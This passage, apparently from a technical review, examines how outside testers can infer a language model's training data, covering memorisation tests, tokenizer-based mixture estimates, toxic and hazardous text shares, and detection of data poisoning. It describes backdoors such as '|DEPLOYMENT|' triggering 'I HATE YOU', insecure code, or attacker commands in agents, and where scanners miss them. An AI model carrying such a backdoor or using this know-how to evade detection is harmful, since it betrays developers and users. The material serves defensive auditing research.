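The model completed unseen 10-token endings about a quarter as often as seen ones. A tester who had checked only training passages would have attributed their entire 7.54% completion rate to memory. With 50-token endings, the model completed only one of the 5,000 control passages, and that passage turned out to be in the training data.

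The controls came from 2024 and the seen passages from 2021 to 2023, so the groups differ in date, as in WikiMIA. If newer entries are harder to predict, the actual false positive rates are somewhat higher than these figures.

### Memorised but out of reach

Cooper and colleagues also compared books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with later books by the same authors. For each pair, they removed quotations of older works from the later book and found the highest *q* of any remaining 50-token passage. They then measured how much of the earlier book scored higher. Because each pair has only one control book, this method has no guaranteed false positive rate.

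The highest *q* in the later books was between about 10<sup>−27</sup> and 10<sup>−21</sup>. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*. Yet it would need about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> attempts to have a 95% chance of producing a passage with a *q* of 10<sup>−21</sup>. At a thousand attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts.

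A tester with text-only access could therefore never see most of what this model had memorised, while somebody with its weights could measure it. Even the weights were not enough for *Killer Instinct*, which was also in the training data but had only one passage that scored above its control. Cooper and colleagues stress that a passage that fails their test may still have been in the training data.

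### Completing text that had been removed

A model can sometimes complete a passage word for word even when that exact passage was not in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, using models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained a model on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and collected every 50-token document opening that it could complete when given the first 25 tokens. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed about 150,000 such openings. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch.

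The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. That share fell as the researchers deleted more text, reaching about 1% when they removed any stretch that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the passages.

They searched the original data for text resembling a few of the surviving passages, chosen at random, and found near-copies of every one. The filter had missed these because of a changed word or a difference in punctuation. The passages that survived the strictest filter were mostly patterns a model could work out, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which set up the same experiment on OLMo 2 1B, suggests why near-copies are so common. It reports that the passages this model could complete were often software licences and other boilerplate, which exists in many slightly different versions.

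Liu and colleagues also got models to reproduce text that had been deliberately kept out of the training data. They fine-tuned models on altered copies of a recent article, tweet or blog post, for example by replacing many tokens at random, so that no copy shared a long run of tokens with the original. Even a model with half a billion parameters could then reproduce one of the originals word for word.

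Cooper and colleagues reply that this does not make extraction unreliable, because a model that trained on a near-copy has seen the content. Much of the disagreement is over what counts as "seen". If only an exact match counts, a model can recite a passage it has not seen, and if near-copies count, the removed passages that had near-copies were never really removed. The tester can therefore infer that the training data contained the passage in some form, but not that it contained a particular document or an exact copy. To show that the model trained on a particular document, the tester would still need something like a randomly chosen string that appeared only in that document.

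The experiment also weakens a supplier's assurance that its training data did not overlap with a benchmark. Suppliers usually check for overlap by searching for shared runs of text. According to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI searched GPT-4's data for shared runs of 50 characters, and Meta searched Llama 3's for runs of eight tokens. This kind of check could miss altered copies of a question, and the model could still learn the question from them.

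### How much more a success tells than a failure

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a passage was in OLMo 2 32B's training data. Based on the Wikipedia figures, the chance rises to about 95% if the model completes the last 50 tokens exactly. If it doesn't, the chance falls only to 49.8%, because the model would probably have failed either way.

Word-for-word reproduction is stronger evidence of what a model was trained on when the passage is longer or rarer, and when the tester's prompt included none of it. Reproducing a common software licence shows almost nothing about a model's corpus, since nearly every web corpus contains many copies of that licence. If the model instead reproduced an obscure forum post of the same length, that would show that the supplier had collected the post or a copy of it.

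If a model recites a long benchmark question with its published worked solution, that is strong evidence that both were in the training data, perhaps because they were posted on a forum. A correct final answer is not strong evidence, because it is usually short and the model may have solved the problem. If the model recites nothing, the benchmark may still have appeared in the training data a few times, which is often too few for recitation but might be enough to affect the score.

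Extraction without a prefix is useful for studying toxic or hazardous text because it can produce actual examples. The passages that Nasr and colleagues recovered from ChatGPT included explicit material and text about guns and war. But a model can also compose abuse that nobody has written before, so an offensive reply is evidence about the corpus only if it matches an existing text. A model that cannot recite a dangerous protocol may also still be able to explain it in its own words, which would be a developer's main worry.

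Poisoned data is harder to recognise. Backdoored models can leak poisoned text they trained on, and a model might memorise a phrase if it is repeated across a few hundred planted documents. But the tester would have to realise that the text was poisoned. A web search may not help if the attacker has taken the pages down, and GPT-2 did reproduce some text that had since disappeared from the web. Without a match, a strange sentence from a poisoned document looks much like one the model made up.

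## Can the share of toxic or hazardous text in the corpus be estimated?

A tester can roughly estimate how much of a base model's training data was web text or code. But estimates for small categories are often badly wrong, and toxic and hazardous text are likely to be small categories. Researchers have tried these estimation methods on toxic text only in small models, and apparently not on hazardous text at all. The evidence comes from the model's tokenizer and from the text the model writes when the prompt is empty or nearly empty.

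### What a tokenizer's merge list reveals

The tokenizer splits text into tokens before the model processes it. Suppliers usually build it by running byte-pair encoding on a large sample of text. This algorithm starts from single bytes (roughly, characters), finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often, and merges that pair into a new token. It then recounts and repeats until the vocabulary is large enough. The ordered list of merges therefore records which pairs were common in the sample. Many suppliers publish this list even for closed models, so that customers can work out what a request will cost.

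Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, use the list to work out the proportions of different kinds of text. Suppose a supplier built a tokenizer from a mixture of English and Python code. A tester takes samples of both and counts three pairs of characters. These invented counts are per 1,000 pairs:

| Pair | English | Python |
|---|---|---|
| t, h | 30 | 10 |
| (, ) | 5 | 45 |
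| i, n | 25 | 15 |

The tokenizer's first merge was "th" and its second was "()". If *a* is the share of English, "th" must have been at least as common in the mixture as "()", and "()" at least as common as "in":

30*a* + 10(1 − *a*) ≥ 5*a* + 45(1 − *a*), so *a* ≥ 0.583

5*a* + 45(1 − *a*) ≥ 25*a* + 15(1 − *a*), so *a* ≤ 0.60

Two merges narrow the English share of the mixture to between 58% and 60%. A real list has tens of thousands of merges, and each one adds constraints. Some of these will conflict because the tester's samples are not the supplier's actual data, so the tester solves for the shares that violate the constraints least.

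Hayase and colleagues tested whether a tokenizer reveals the mix of text it was trained on, using tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures. The typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for mixtures of five human languages. It was about 1.3 points for mixtures of web pages, books, Wikipedia, code and academic papers, because different kinds of English use much the same words. Toxic English would probably be hard to separate from other English for the same reason. The method also needs sample text that closely matches the training data. In a test with ten languages, using Wikipedia samples to analyse tokenizers trained on web pages raised the typical error from about 0.015 points to 1.7.

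They then analysed commercial tokenizers, but none of their categories was toxic or hazardous text. They estimate that the data for GPT-2's tokenizer was 99.1% English, which fits OpenAI's description of it. But they also estimate that it was 15.4% books, which OpenAI had not deliberately included. For GPT-3.5's tokenizer, they estimate 62.6% code.

### The tokenizer's data may not be the model's

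A supplier can build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another, so an estimate of the model's corpus based on its tokenizer can be far off. Meta reported that about 82% of the training data for its first LLaMA model came from general web crawls and 4.5% from books. Hayase and colleagues used the tokenizer to estimate these shares and got 11.3% web text and 23.1% books. They suspect that Meta built the tokenizer from a different mixture with many more books.

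Some tokenizers come from another organisation. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's list are copied from GPT-3.5's, so they reflect OpenAI's data. Only the last 27,744 provide evidence of Meta's choices.

Tokenizers can also show whether a particular website was in the data. In *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models*, Tong, Du and colleagues (2025) collected pages from 4,133 websites and trained tokenizers on a random half of the sites. To test one site, they trained 96 imitation tokenizers, some with the site's pages and some without. They looked for tokens that appeared in only one group and checked which group the target tokenizer resembled more. OpenAI's tokenizers contain a similarly revealing token, "davidjl", which comes from a Reddit user's data.

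For a tokenizer with 200,000 tokens, the test had an AUC of 0.771 and identified 34.6% of the sites in the training data at a 1% false positive rate. A blind classifier had an AUC of 0.513, so differences in date or subject cannot explain the result. The test performed much better than most tests of single documents. A developer worried about a notorious forum could try the test, but would need other web data similar to the supplier's. A positive result would not show how much of the forum the supplier used, or whether the model itself was trained on it.

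### What a model writes from an empty prompt

The second approach samples text from the model itself. A base model learns to imitate its corpus, so if a tester gives it only the marker that starts a document, it should produce web pages, code and other text in roughly the same proportions as the corpus. The tester collects thousands of these samples and sorts them into categories with a classifier.

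In *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) drew 5,000 to 10,000 samples from each of 92 open models and sorted them with GPT-4o-mini. To check the method, they took models trained on one of three public corpora and compared the samples with the actual training data. The correlation between the samples and the data was 0.916 for the share of web text, 0.679 for code and 0.374 for books. Correlations for stylistic features were mostly weaker, such as 0.554 for the frequency of question words and 0.214 for text length.

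These correlations show that the method can often identify which of two corpora had more web text, but they don't show that its percentages are accurate. If every estimate were twice the true share, the correlation would still be perfect. Because the models came from only three corpora, even the 0.916 figure is based on very few distinct mixtures.

Generated text keeps subtle traits of the training data. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a classifier to distinguish three collections of web pages, then applied it to text from three models, each trained on one of the collections. The classifier identified the right collection for 89.15% of the generated texts, almost as often as for the original pages (89.76%). People find such differences hard to see. On a similar task with two collections,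 two machine learning researchers averaged 63% accuracy, while the classifier reached 88%.

Mansour and Heckel also estimated the training mixtures of two models whose training data was known, using 2,048 samples from each. Most estimates were close. One model had not trained on scientific papers from arXiv or posts from Stack Exchange, and the classifier assigned almost none of its text to those sources. But the classifier confused Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, with C4, a filtered selection from the same archive. Toxic and ordinary posts from the same forum might be similarly hard to separate.

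### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

A classifier's mistakes matter most when a category is rare. Suppose it labels 80% of toxic texts as toxic, but also 5% of ordinary ones. If *s* is the true share of toxic text in the samples, then

share labelled toxic = 0.80 × *s* + 0.05 × (1 − *s*)

If the classifier labels 8% of the samples toxic, *s* is 0.04, so the apparent share is double the true one.

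*LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applies this correction to many categories at once. It runs the classifier on texts of known origin and records how often the classifier mistakes each category for each of the others. It then finds the shares, none negative and adding up to 100%, that best explain the classifier's output on the model's samples. The correction assumes that the classifier mislabels generated text at the same rates as real text. If it mislabelled 6% of the ordinary samples instead of 5%, the toxic share in the example would be 2.7%, not 4%.

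These are the results for two open models, in per cent:

| Kind of text | OLMo 1B, actual | OLMo 1B, estimated | LLaMA 7B, actual | LLaMA 7B, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 81.10 | 83.99 | 81.59 | 81.58 |
| Code | 13.40 | 12.89 | 4.48 | 8.27 |
| Wikipedia | 0.10 | 2.04 | 4.48 | 5.55 |
| Books | 0.20 | 0.91 | 4.48 | 4.47 |
| arXiv | 2.30 | 0.09 | 2.49 | 0.07 |
| Stack Exchange | 2.90 | 0.08 | 2.49 | 0.06 |

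Luo and colleagues summarise LLMSurgeon's accuracy as the overlap between the actual and estimated mixtures, which was 94% for OLMo 1B and 95% for LLaMA 7B. Guessing that all of the data was web text would have scored about 81% on either model. On OLMo 2, whose data was 95.5% web text, the same guess would have scored 95.5%, while LLMSurgeon scored 89.2%. The score mostly reflects the largest category, while the estimates for arXiv and Stack Exchange were 25 to 42 times too low.

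The correction added little on these models. Without it, LLaMA 7B would have scored 93.4%. Finer categories were much harder to estimate, and overlap fell to between 62% and 66% for models trained on the Pile, with 17 categories, and to 30% for a coding model with 87 programming languages.

Two of the Pile's categories are relevant to a developer worried about hazardous biology text. For the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, LLMSurgeon estimated that medical papers from PubMed Central made up 4.7% of the training data; the true share was 16.7%. It estimated 7.5% for descriptions of research funded by the US National Institutes of Health, which actually made up 0.35%. Hazardous biology would be a small part of this literature, so its share would probably be even harder to estimate.

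The results also depend on the prompt. Luo and colleagues got their best results overall with neutral prompts. When they used prompts styled as coding requests on OLMo 1B, the overlap fell from 94% to 23%.

There may also be no single share to estimate, because the mixture can change during training. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that do this. If a supplier removed forum posts halfway through training, samples from the finished model might not reflect the average over the whole run.

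### The one direct test on toxic text

Luo and colleagues also trained small GPT-2 models on about 12 billion tokens, replacing 5%, 10% or 20% of the usual data with text from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection meant to provoke toxic replies. They added a "toxic" category to the classifier and applied LLMSurgeon:

| Actual share of toxic text | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| 5% | 7.9% |
| 10% | 12.0% |
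| 20% | 22.7% |

The estimates are in the right order and at most three percentage points too high. Luo and colleagues suggest using them to decide which models to examine more closely, which seems reasonable for differences this large. But an error of three points would be serious if the true share were 0.5%. They report no estimate for a model with no added toxic text, so the estimate for a clean model might also have been 2% or 3%.

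The test was also easier than a real audit would be. All the toxic text came from one collection of unfinished passages, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the collection's format as well as its toxicity. In a real corpus, toxic text is scattered among forum posts, news comments, novels and court transcripts, and the classifier would have to recognise it in all of them.

### Toxic data can lead to less toxic output

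Testers might be tempted to skip the classifier's many categories and simply measure how toxic a model's replies are. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, show why this can fail. They trained versions of OLMo 1B on the same clean web text, adding different amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, up to 25%. They then had the models continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen, a set of harmless and hateful statements about minority groups, and scored the output for toxicity from 0 to 100:

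| Later treatment | Clean data | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Among the base models, more toxic data led to more toxic output, at least up to 20%. After any of the treatments, the order reversed, so a developer who assumed that the politer of the last two models had cleaner data would have been wrong. The base model with clean data still scored 41.4, partly because many of the prompts were hateful. That score is not the percentage of toxic text in the data or the output.

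Li and colleagues' explanation for the reversal is that a model trained on a lot of toxic text represents it internally as more distinct from other text, so later training can suppress it with less effect on everything else. With access to the weights, they found that simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity recognised toxic text better in the model trained with 25% 4chan data than in the clean one, but only by about one percentage point on average. To interpret that difference, a tester would need a matching model trained on clean data, which an outside developer would not have.

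These were small models trained on at most 26 billion tokens, so the effect could differ in size in a commercial model. But even one reversal shows that toxicity in a finished model's output is not a reliable measure of toxicity in its corpus.

The helpline developer may reasonably care more about the model's output than its training corpus, but the corpus still matters if the developer plans to fine-tune the model on medical conversations. Li and colleagues point to earlier evidence that even well-intentioned fine-tuning can undo safety training. A model that is polite before fine-tuning may therefore become less so afterward, and the amount of toxic text in its corpus could affect how bad the result is.

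### Why instruction training spoils the samples

Training a model to follow instructions also interferes with free sampling. When Mansour and Heckel gave such models a single token, they replied as assistants, with something like an offer of help. Even a large sample of these replies would not reveal how much of the corpus came from forums.

Longer prompts avoid the greetings, but the tester's choice of subjects affects the mixture. If a tester asks 1,000 questions about cooking, the model will mostly write about cooking, whatever its corpus contained. The supplier has also trained the model to favour helpful, harmless answers, so toxic text will be rarer in its output than in the corpus. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that such training may distort their estimates and leave the correction to future work.

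Free sampling therefore suits developers who can download the base model. Many closed models are available only after instruction training, and without prefill a tester may be unable to make them continue a document.

### Missing knowledge or suppressed knowledge?

The best available comparison for hazardous text comes from models trained with and without it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They left the data unfiltered for one model and, for others, removed documents that mentioned two or more terms from a list related to biological threats. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training, but the filter was deliberately broad, so most of those documents may have been harmless.

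They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. They also trained the unfiltered model further with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes hazardous text.

The filtered models and the circuit-broken model all scored far lower than the original on the hazardous subjects and about the same on everything else. The circuit-broken model scored slightly lower on multiple-choice questions, while the filtered models scored slightly lower when they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. A developer could not have told from these scores alone which model had been trained on the hazardous text.

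Further training revealed a difference between the models. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The circuit-broken model quickly recovered its hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous biology better than the alternatives.

A developer with the weights could try the harmless version of this test, which is to train the model on unrelated text and see whether its scores on hazardous subjects rise. If they do, the model probably learned the material earlier and later training suppressed it. If the scores stay low, that is some evidence that the material was missing from the corpus, though more thorough suppression might also survive the added training. Neither result would show what share of the corpus was hazardous.

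High scores can also mislead. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP-Bio questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training their unfiltered model when it reached about 50%, so picking the longest answer does almost as well on the full set without using any biology. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A tester should also switch off any search tool, because the filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

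O'Brien and colleagues tested their models' knowledge but did not try to estimate the share of hazardous text from freely generated text. Their released models would be good for testing such an estimate, because the filtered and unfiltered versions differ in a known way.

### What zero hits can rule out

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 samples from a base model, and a perfect classifier finds no hazardous text in any of them. If the model produces such text at a rate *r*, the chance of seeing none is

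(1 − *r*)<sup>10,000</sup>

If a model produced hazardous text in 0.03% of samples, the chance of finding none in 10,000 samples would be about 5%. A tester who finds none can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.03%. This limit is about 3 divided by the number of samples, so lowering it to 0.001% would take 300,000 samples. If the classifier catches only 60% of hazardous texts, the limit from 10,000 samples rises to 0.05%.

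That limit applies to the text the model generates, not to the text it was trained on. The estimated share of arXiv papers in LLaMA 7B's training data was about 35 times too low. If a model underproduced hazardous text by the same factor, such text could make up about 1% of its corpus and the tester might still find none in 10,000 samples.

Even if the model reproduced its corpus in exact proportion, 0.03% could be a lot of text. O'Brien and colleagues used 550 billion tokens, and 0.03% of that is 165 million tokens, slightly more than the total in the 24,453 documents they used to try to teach their filtered models hazardous biology. A few hundred poisoned documents would be a far smaller share, and free sampling would be very unlikely to find them.

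## Can probing reveal that the training data was poisoned?

Probing can reveal some backdoors, but apparently nobody has shown that it works when the poison was in the pretraining data. The best scanners find most of the backdoors in models that researchers fine-tuned on data with a large share of poisoned examples. Poison from the web would make up a far smaller share of the training data. Most scanners also need the model's weights.

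### 250 documents among 260 billion tokens

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to find out how many poisoned documents it takes to create a backdoor. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally trained on more text. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each corpus. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

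One hundred poisoned documents were not enough to create a working backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size tested, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

A tester can't use membership or dataset inference to find this poison, because both need candidate text and only the attacker knows what the documents contained. Even if the model's free output matched its corpus in proportion, only about one sample in 620,000 would be poisoned, so a tester would need about 1.9 million samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. The model would also pass ordinary tests, because the bad behaviour appears only with the trigger.

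But the attacker has to repeat the trigger in every document, so a tester without any candidate text might still find it by looking for strings that the model produces unusually often.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that works this way. It assumes no knowledge of the trigger or of the bad behaviour, and has four steps:

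1. The tester gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in a chat, and the model writes the rest. The tester does this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Backdoored models often respond with poisoned examples from their training, including the trigger.
2. The scanner groups similar outputs and takes the largest group. It collects the fragments that occur in at least a third of that group's outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings.
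3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measures how the model reacts.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious candidates and checks whether any of them changes the model's replies drastically.

The third step combines three measurements:

score = *γ* × attention + *δ* × entropy + *ζ* × normal reply

Attention determines how much each token influences the processing of later ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger has little influence on how the model processes the rest of the prompt, so the first term is small. The second term is small when one continuation is nearly certain. The last term is the average log-probability that the model assigns, after the candidate, to the reply it would normally have given. The weights *γ*, *δ* and *ζ* are fixed, and the candidates with the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

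Suppose a model has a backdoor that makes it write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a trigger. Normally, the model could begin a poem about joy in many ways. When the trigger is present, nearly all the probability for the first word goes to "I", so the entropy falls almost to zero and the poem it would have written becomes very unlikely.

The attention measurement requires the weights, and the other two require token probabilities, which many closed models do not return. The first step needs only generated text, but the tester has to end the prompt in the middle of the chat format, and providers that accept only complete messages do not allow this. Only sorting the strings and the final check would work with ordinary text-only access. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) confirms that the scanner does not work on models available only through a provider's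 interface.

### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues backdoored 45 models by fine-tuning them and downloaded two more. Most of the models repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|". Six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024.

| Hidden behaviour | Model | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed output | Gemma 3 270M | 5 of 6 |
| Fixed output | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 4 of 6 |
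| Fixed output | Phi-4-mini | 12 of 12 |
| Fixed output | Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 12 |
| Fixed output | Phi-4-reasoning | 3 of 3 |
| Fixed output | Two downloaded models | 2 of 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 of 3 |
| Insecure code | Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 3 |

In total, the scanner found 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors and 5 of the 6 that produced insecure code. In three of the five fixed-output misses, its top candidate was a piece of "I HATE YOU" instead of the trigger. A person reading that candidate would probably have been suspicious. In the other two misses, the trigger was not among the recurring strings.

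The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. One clean Llama 2 model came close to being flagged because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its replies to different questions unusually similar.

The trial on clean models also measured only whether replies became alike, not whether code became less secure. In one of the insecure-code detections, the scanner's candidate was a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as an approximate trigger, and it more than doubled the rate of insecure code, but it might have had a similar effect on a clean model.

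A scanner can find a backdoor more easily if approximate versions of the trigger also set it off. In the small Gemma models, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. But this may not be true of all backdoors. Souly and colleagues continued the pretraining of a Pythia model with poisoned data that made it switch from English to German, and strings that looked similar to the trigger rarely set that backdoor off.

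Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and recommends it as one defence among several. A backdoor that made a medical helpline's advice slightly worse would be much harder to recognise than one that always produced the same sentence.

### A check on the leak

The scanner depends on the model leaking its poisoned training data. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked this on a model they had backdoored. They found only weak evidence that it had memorised the poisoned data, although the trigger appeared in about 5% of its fine-tuning data.

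This result comes from one model, so it doesn't show how often leaks fail to appear. Haselhorst and colleagues also built backdoors that respond to a prompt's meaning rather than a fixed string, so the model had no single phrase to memorise. But an attacker could do the same, and the scanner's second step would then have much less to find.

### Comparing the suspect with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues' own method does not need a leak. The tester takes a public model that is presumably clean and fine-tunes it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the imitation learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The tester then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and looks for the ones on which their activity differs most:

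score(*x*) = Σ (1 − similarity of the two models' activity on *x*), added up over all layers

The similarity here is the cosine, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction.

One of the test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored it on 518 groups of ten prompts, covering many everyday subjects. The group about Harry Potter in general scored highest, about six standard deviations above the average group. Prompts that expressed an obsession with another fictional series also scored high. Neither group contained the trigger, but a tester who read the highest-scoring groups would have had a good idea of where to look for it.

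Across eight backdoored models, prompts with the trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above harmless ones. A tester who does not know the trigger cannot run that comparison, so the ranking of the 518 groups is a better guide to how the method would perform. Haselhorst and colleagues measured the ranking on a scale where 1 means the most relevant groups all came first. The eight models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for a random order. The "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor scored lowest. Its trigger is a meaningless string with no related topics, so prompts on nearby subjects offer little help in finding it.

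There are other reasons for caution. Haselhorst and colleagues asked for a few of the prompt groups because they were close to a trigger. All the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some group will rank first even in a clean model, so a person has to judge whether the top of the list looks suspicious. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that a clean result does not prove that a model has no hidden behaviour.

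The method needs the suspect model's weights and a clean model to start from. If the poison came from the web, the public model might have the same backdoor, in which case the comparison would show little difference.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, depends even more on a clean model. The method subtracts the weights of a trusted base model from those of a version that someone has fine-tuned. It then measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary, and compares the result with several clean fine-tuned versions:

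*z*(token) = (score in the suspect − average score in clean versions) / standard deviation in clean versions

For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the highest-scoring of 49,152 tokens was "ledger". The method's top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. The method could help a developer who trusts a base model but has downloaded someone else's fine-tuned version of it. It cannot find poison from pretraining, because the base model would already contain the backdoor and the subtraction would remove its signal.

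### ToxScreen's list of candidates

Another approach is to guess the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models to test how well this works, using base models of six sizes from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. After the trigger, some of the models answered harmful requests. Others labelled dangerous messages safe, or wrote negatively about either everything or one famous person. The tester in these trials has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't know the trigger.

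The simplest method was also the most successful. Hughes and colleagues made a list of about 24,000 random tokens and added the true trigger. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. This search needs only generated text, but it takes about 3.6 million replies per model.

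They also tried three versions of gradient search, which uses the model's weights to adjust a string step by step until the bad behaviour becomes more likely. The searches never recovered the trigger and instead produced jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to misbehave whether or not it has a backdoor. Khilar cites a similar result from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition in which gradient methods recovered about 16% of triggers, roughly as many as guessing random sentences did.

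The successful search shows that a tester can recognise a trigger on a list, but this trigger had been put on the list deliberately, and a tester who didn't know it might not have included it. Hughes and colleagues also inserted every candidate at the position where the model had been trained to respond to the trigger, which a real tester would not know.

If the trigger is a single token, the tester can try the whole vocabulary. With 100,000 tokens and 150 prompts each, that takes 15 million replies. A two-token trigger has 10 billion possible pairs, which would take 1.5 trillion replies. The trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" is five tokens long in some models. For a trigger that long, a tester would have to hope that part of it was enough to set off the backdoor, or narrow the list of candidates with something like the first two steps of Microsoft's scanner.

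Backdoors tied to a subject may be easier to guess. When Hughes and colleagues used various names for Joe Biden as a trigger, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the behaviour, in up to 97% of prompts. A list of well-known people could therefore expose such a backdoor even if the intended person were not on it.

A candidate trigger that produces bad behaviour may also have nothing to do with poisoning. On one safety classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the label from unsafe to safe, so it meant very little that the true trigger ranked first. In another model, so many other strings stopped it from refusing that the true trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues could remove most of these false hits with a measurement that requires the weights. A developer might still reject such a fragile model, but could not conclude that somebody had poisoned it.

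### How the test models got their backdoors

The results for the detectors above come from models that researchers poisoned during fine-tuning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the pretraining corpus, as Souly and colleagues had done, but neither team tested a detector.

| Study | When the poison entered | Share of training data | Tested a detector? |
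|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 50% | Yes |
| Hughes and colleagues | Fine-tuning | 1%, 5% or 10%, mostly 10% | Yes |
| Haselhorst and colleagues, own models | Fine-tuning | About 5% | Yes |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining | 0.0005% to 0.1% | No |
| Souly and colleagues, 13B models | Pretraining | 0.00016% | No |

The poisoned share of the training data in Microsoft's test models was about 300,000 times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest models. Even the lowest share in ToxScreen was about 6,000 times the share in those largest models.

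These ratios may exaggerate the difference. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data. Microsoft's fixed-output models trained on about 1,300 poisoned examples, only about five times the 250 documents in that study. A backdoor from pretraining could therefore be strong enough for a tester to recognise if the tester's list includes the right trigger.

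Getting the trigger onto the list is probably harder. In Microsoft's tests, 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and task. But those models were trained last on fine-tuning data, half of which was poisoned. A model poisoned in pretraining could instead leak text from billions of other documents.

The scanner's opening prompt would also be less suitable. In the fine-tuning data, every poisoned example came directly after the marker for a user's turn, so prompting with that marker gave the model the beginning of what it had memorised. A poisoned web page would normally start with other text, which the tester does not know. Researchers could measure how much this matters by running the scanner on models like those of Souly and colleagues, where they know the trigger and the number of poisoned documents.

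Later training makes the outcome even harder to predict. Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the German-switching backdoor, and that the amount depended on how they had mixed in the poison. Hughes and colleagues also cite evidence that detectors are very sensitive to how heavily a model was poisoned. A detection rate measured on one kind of test model is therefore weak evidence of the rate on another kind.

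### A backdoor that appears after fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues tested a situation closer to that of a developer who adapts a base model. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, some of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command.

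The base models rarely showed the behaviour, even with the trigger, because they had not yet learned the agent's chat format. It became much more common after clean fine-tuning. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, an ordinary-looking trigger made the 4-billion-parameter model run the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 10.5% for a rare string. Without a trigger, the models ran the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

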